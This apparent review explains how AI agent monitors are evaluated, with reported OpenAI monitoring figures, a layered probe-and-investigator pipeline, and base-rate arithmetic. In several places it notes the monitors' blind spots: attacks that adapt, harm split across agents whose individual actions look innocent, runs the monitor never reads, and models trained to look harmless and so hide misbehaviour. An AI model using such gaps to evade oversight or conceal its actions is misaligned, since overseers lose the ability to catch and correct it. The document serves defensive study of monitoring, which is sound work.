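Splitting the data at random into a training set and a test set isn't always enough. The same nightly job may appear in both, so the detector has already seen the behaviour it is supposed to recognise as harmless. Ndichu and colleagues recommend splitting by date instead (for example, training on the first 70% of a period and testing on the rest) and reporting how performance changes over time. This would be particularly useful for agents, since a new model or tool can suddenly change normal behaviour.

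Nearly all tests use attacks recorded or written before the detector existed. A real attacker who keeps getting blocked will try something else. Few studies test for this, although Dang used a simulated attacker that adapted, and Brown and colleagues used people who knew how the monitor worked.

Results from fixed attacks are still useful, because a detector that misses them will presumably do no better against someone who is trying to avoid it. But recall on fixed attacks is only an upper limit on recall against a determined attacker.

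Some failures appear only in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long-running tasks and released to a limited group of its own staff. The model failed in ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. A longer run gives an agent more opportunities to do something unwanted, most of which never arise in a test made of short tasks.

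### OpenAI's internal monitoring

OpenAI has published some of the figures needed for the arithmetic above, taken from monitoring its own agents. Ellis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that by March 2026 the monitoring system had run for five months and analysed tens of millions of internal coding runs. About 1,000 of them led to moderate-severity alerts that a person had to review, and none reached the highest severity. Many of the 1,000 came from deliberate tests.

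The monitor sent fewer than one run in 10,000 to human reviewers, or about seven a day. That is far below the 10% limit used in research, and a small team could read every alert. A false-positive rate low enough for practical use therefore seems achievable, at least for coding work inside one company.

The figures don't show how many harmful runs the monitor missed. The absence of top-severity alerts could mean that no serious incidents occurred or that the monitor failed to recognise them.

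Recall estimates cover only the runs that the monitor read. If a monitor with 90% recall reads 60% of a company's runs, it can catch only 54% of the harmful ones, assuming harm is equally common in the unread runs. Harm may well be more common there, in which case the monitor would catch a smaller share.

In August 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring requirement to all reinforcement-learning training and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. For its then-upcoming model Astra, which it thought might have critical hacking abilities, it required monitoring of all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, although this varies a lot by type of work.

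A company could hardly afford to have its best model read all agent activity at length, so OpenAI screens it in stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers before a person responds: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The probes monitor a model's internal activity while it writes, and they run on every token. Flagged activity goes to slower, more expensive investigators that examine the agent's tool actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

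In a hypothetical example, the first layer flags 5% of the harmless sessions in the million, which leaves 50,000. A reviewer passes on 2% of those, leaving 1,000, and an investigator passes on 5% of the remainder, leaving 50 for analysts to read. The overall false-positive rate is 0.005%, though no single layer has a rate below 2%. If each layer also keeps 95% of the harmful sessions, about 8.6 of the 10 reach the analysts, so about one in seven alerts is a real attack.

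Real layers probably wouldn't perform this well. The harmless sessions that reach the second layer are the ones the first flagged, so they are harder to clear than average. Recall also falls with every layer, and an attack that the first one misses never reaches the others. This is a particular risk when each agent's part of a campaign looks innocent. A probe can pick up earlier context within one agent's run, because that context affects the model's internal activity, but it has no information about other agents' actions unless those appear in the conversation.

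According to the October account, OpenAI tests the system by running the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and having people try to defeat the monitoring. Recorded incidents are the easiest to score, but they over-represent attacks that the designers already know about. An audit can find unknown attacks if it includes unflagged sessions, but the base-rate problem applies here too. If one in every million sessions is a harmful one that the monitor missed, a random audit of 1,000 sessions has about a 0.1% chance of including one.

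OpenAI also discusses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they are doing. If a developer trains a model to avoid triggering the monitor, the model may learn to behave well or only to look harmless, and the number of alerts would fall either way.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) gives the fullest outside account of an attempt to defeat the monitoring. Starting on July 21, Rein and Kaufman spent three weeks testing the system as it stood up to that date, before the August changes, and found several new vulnerabilities.
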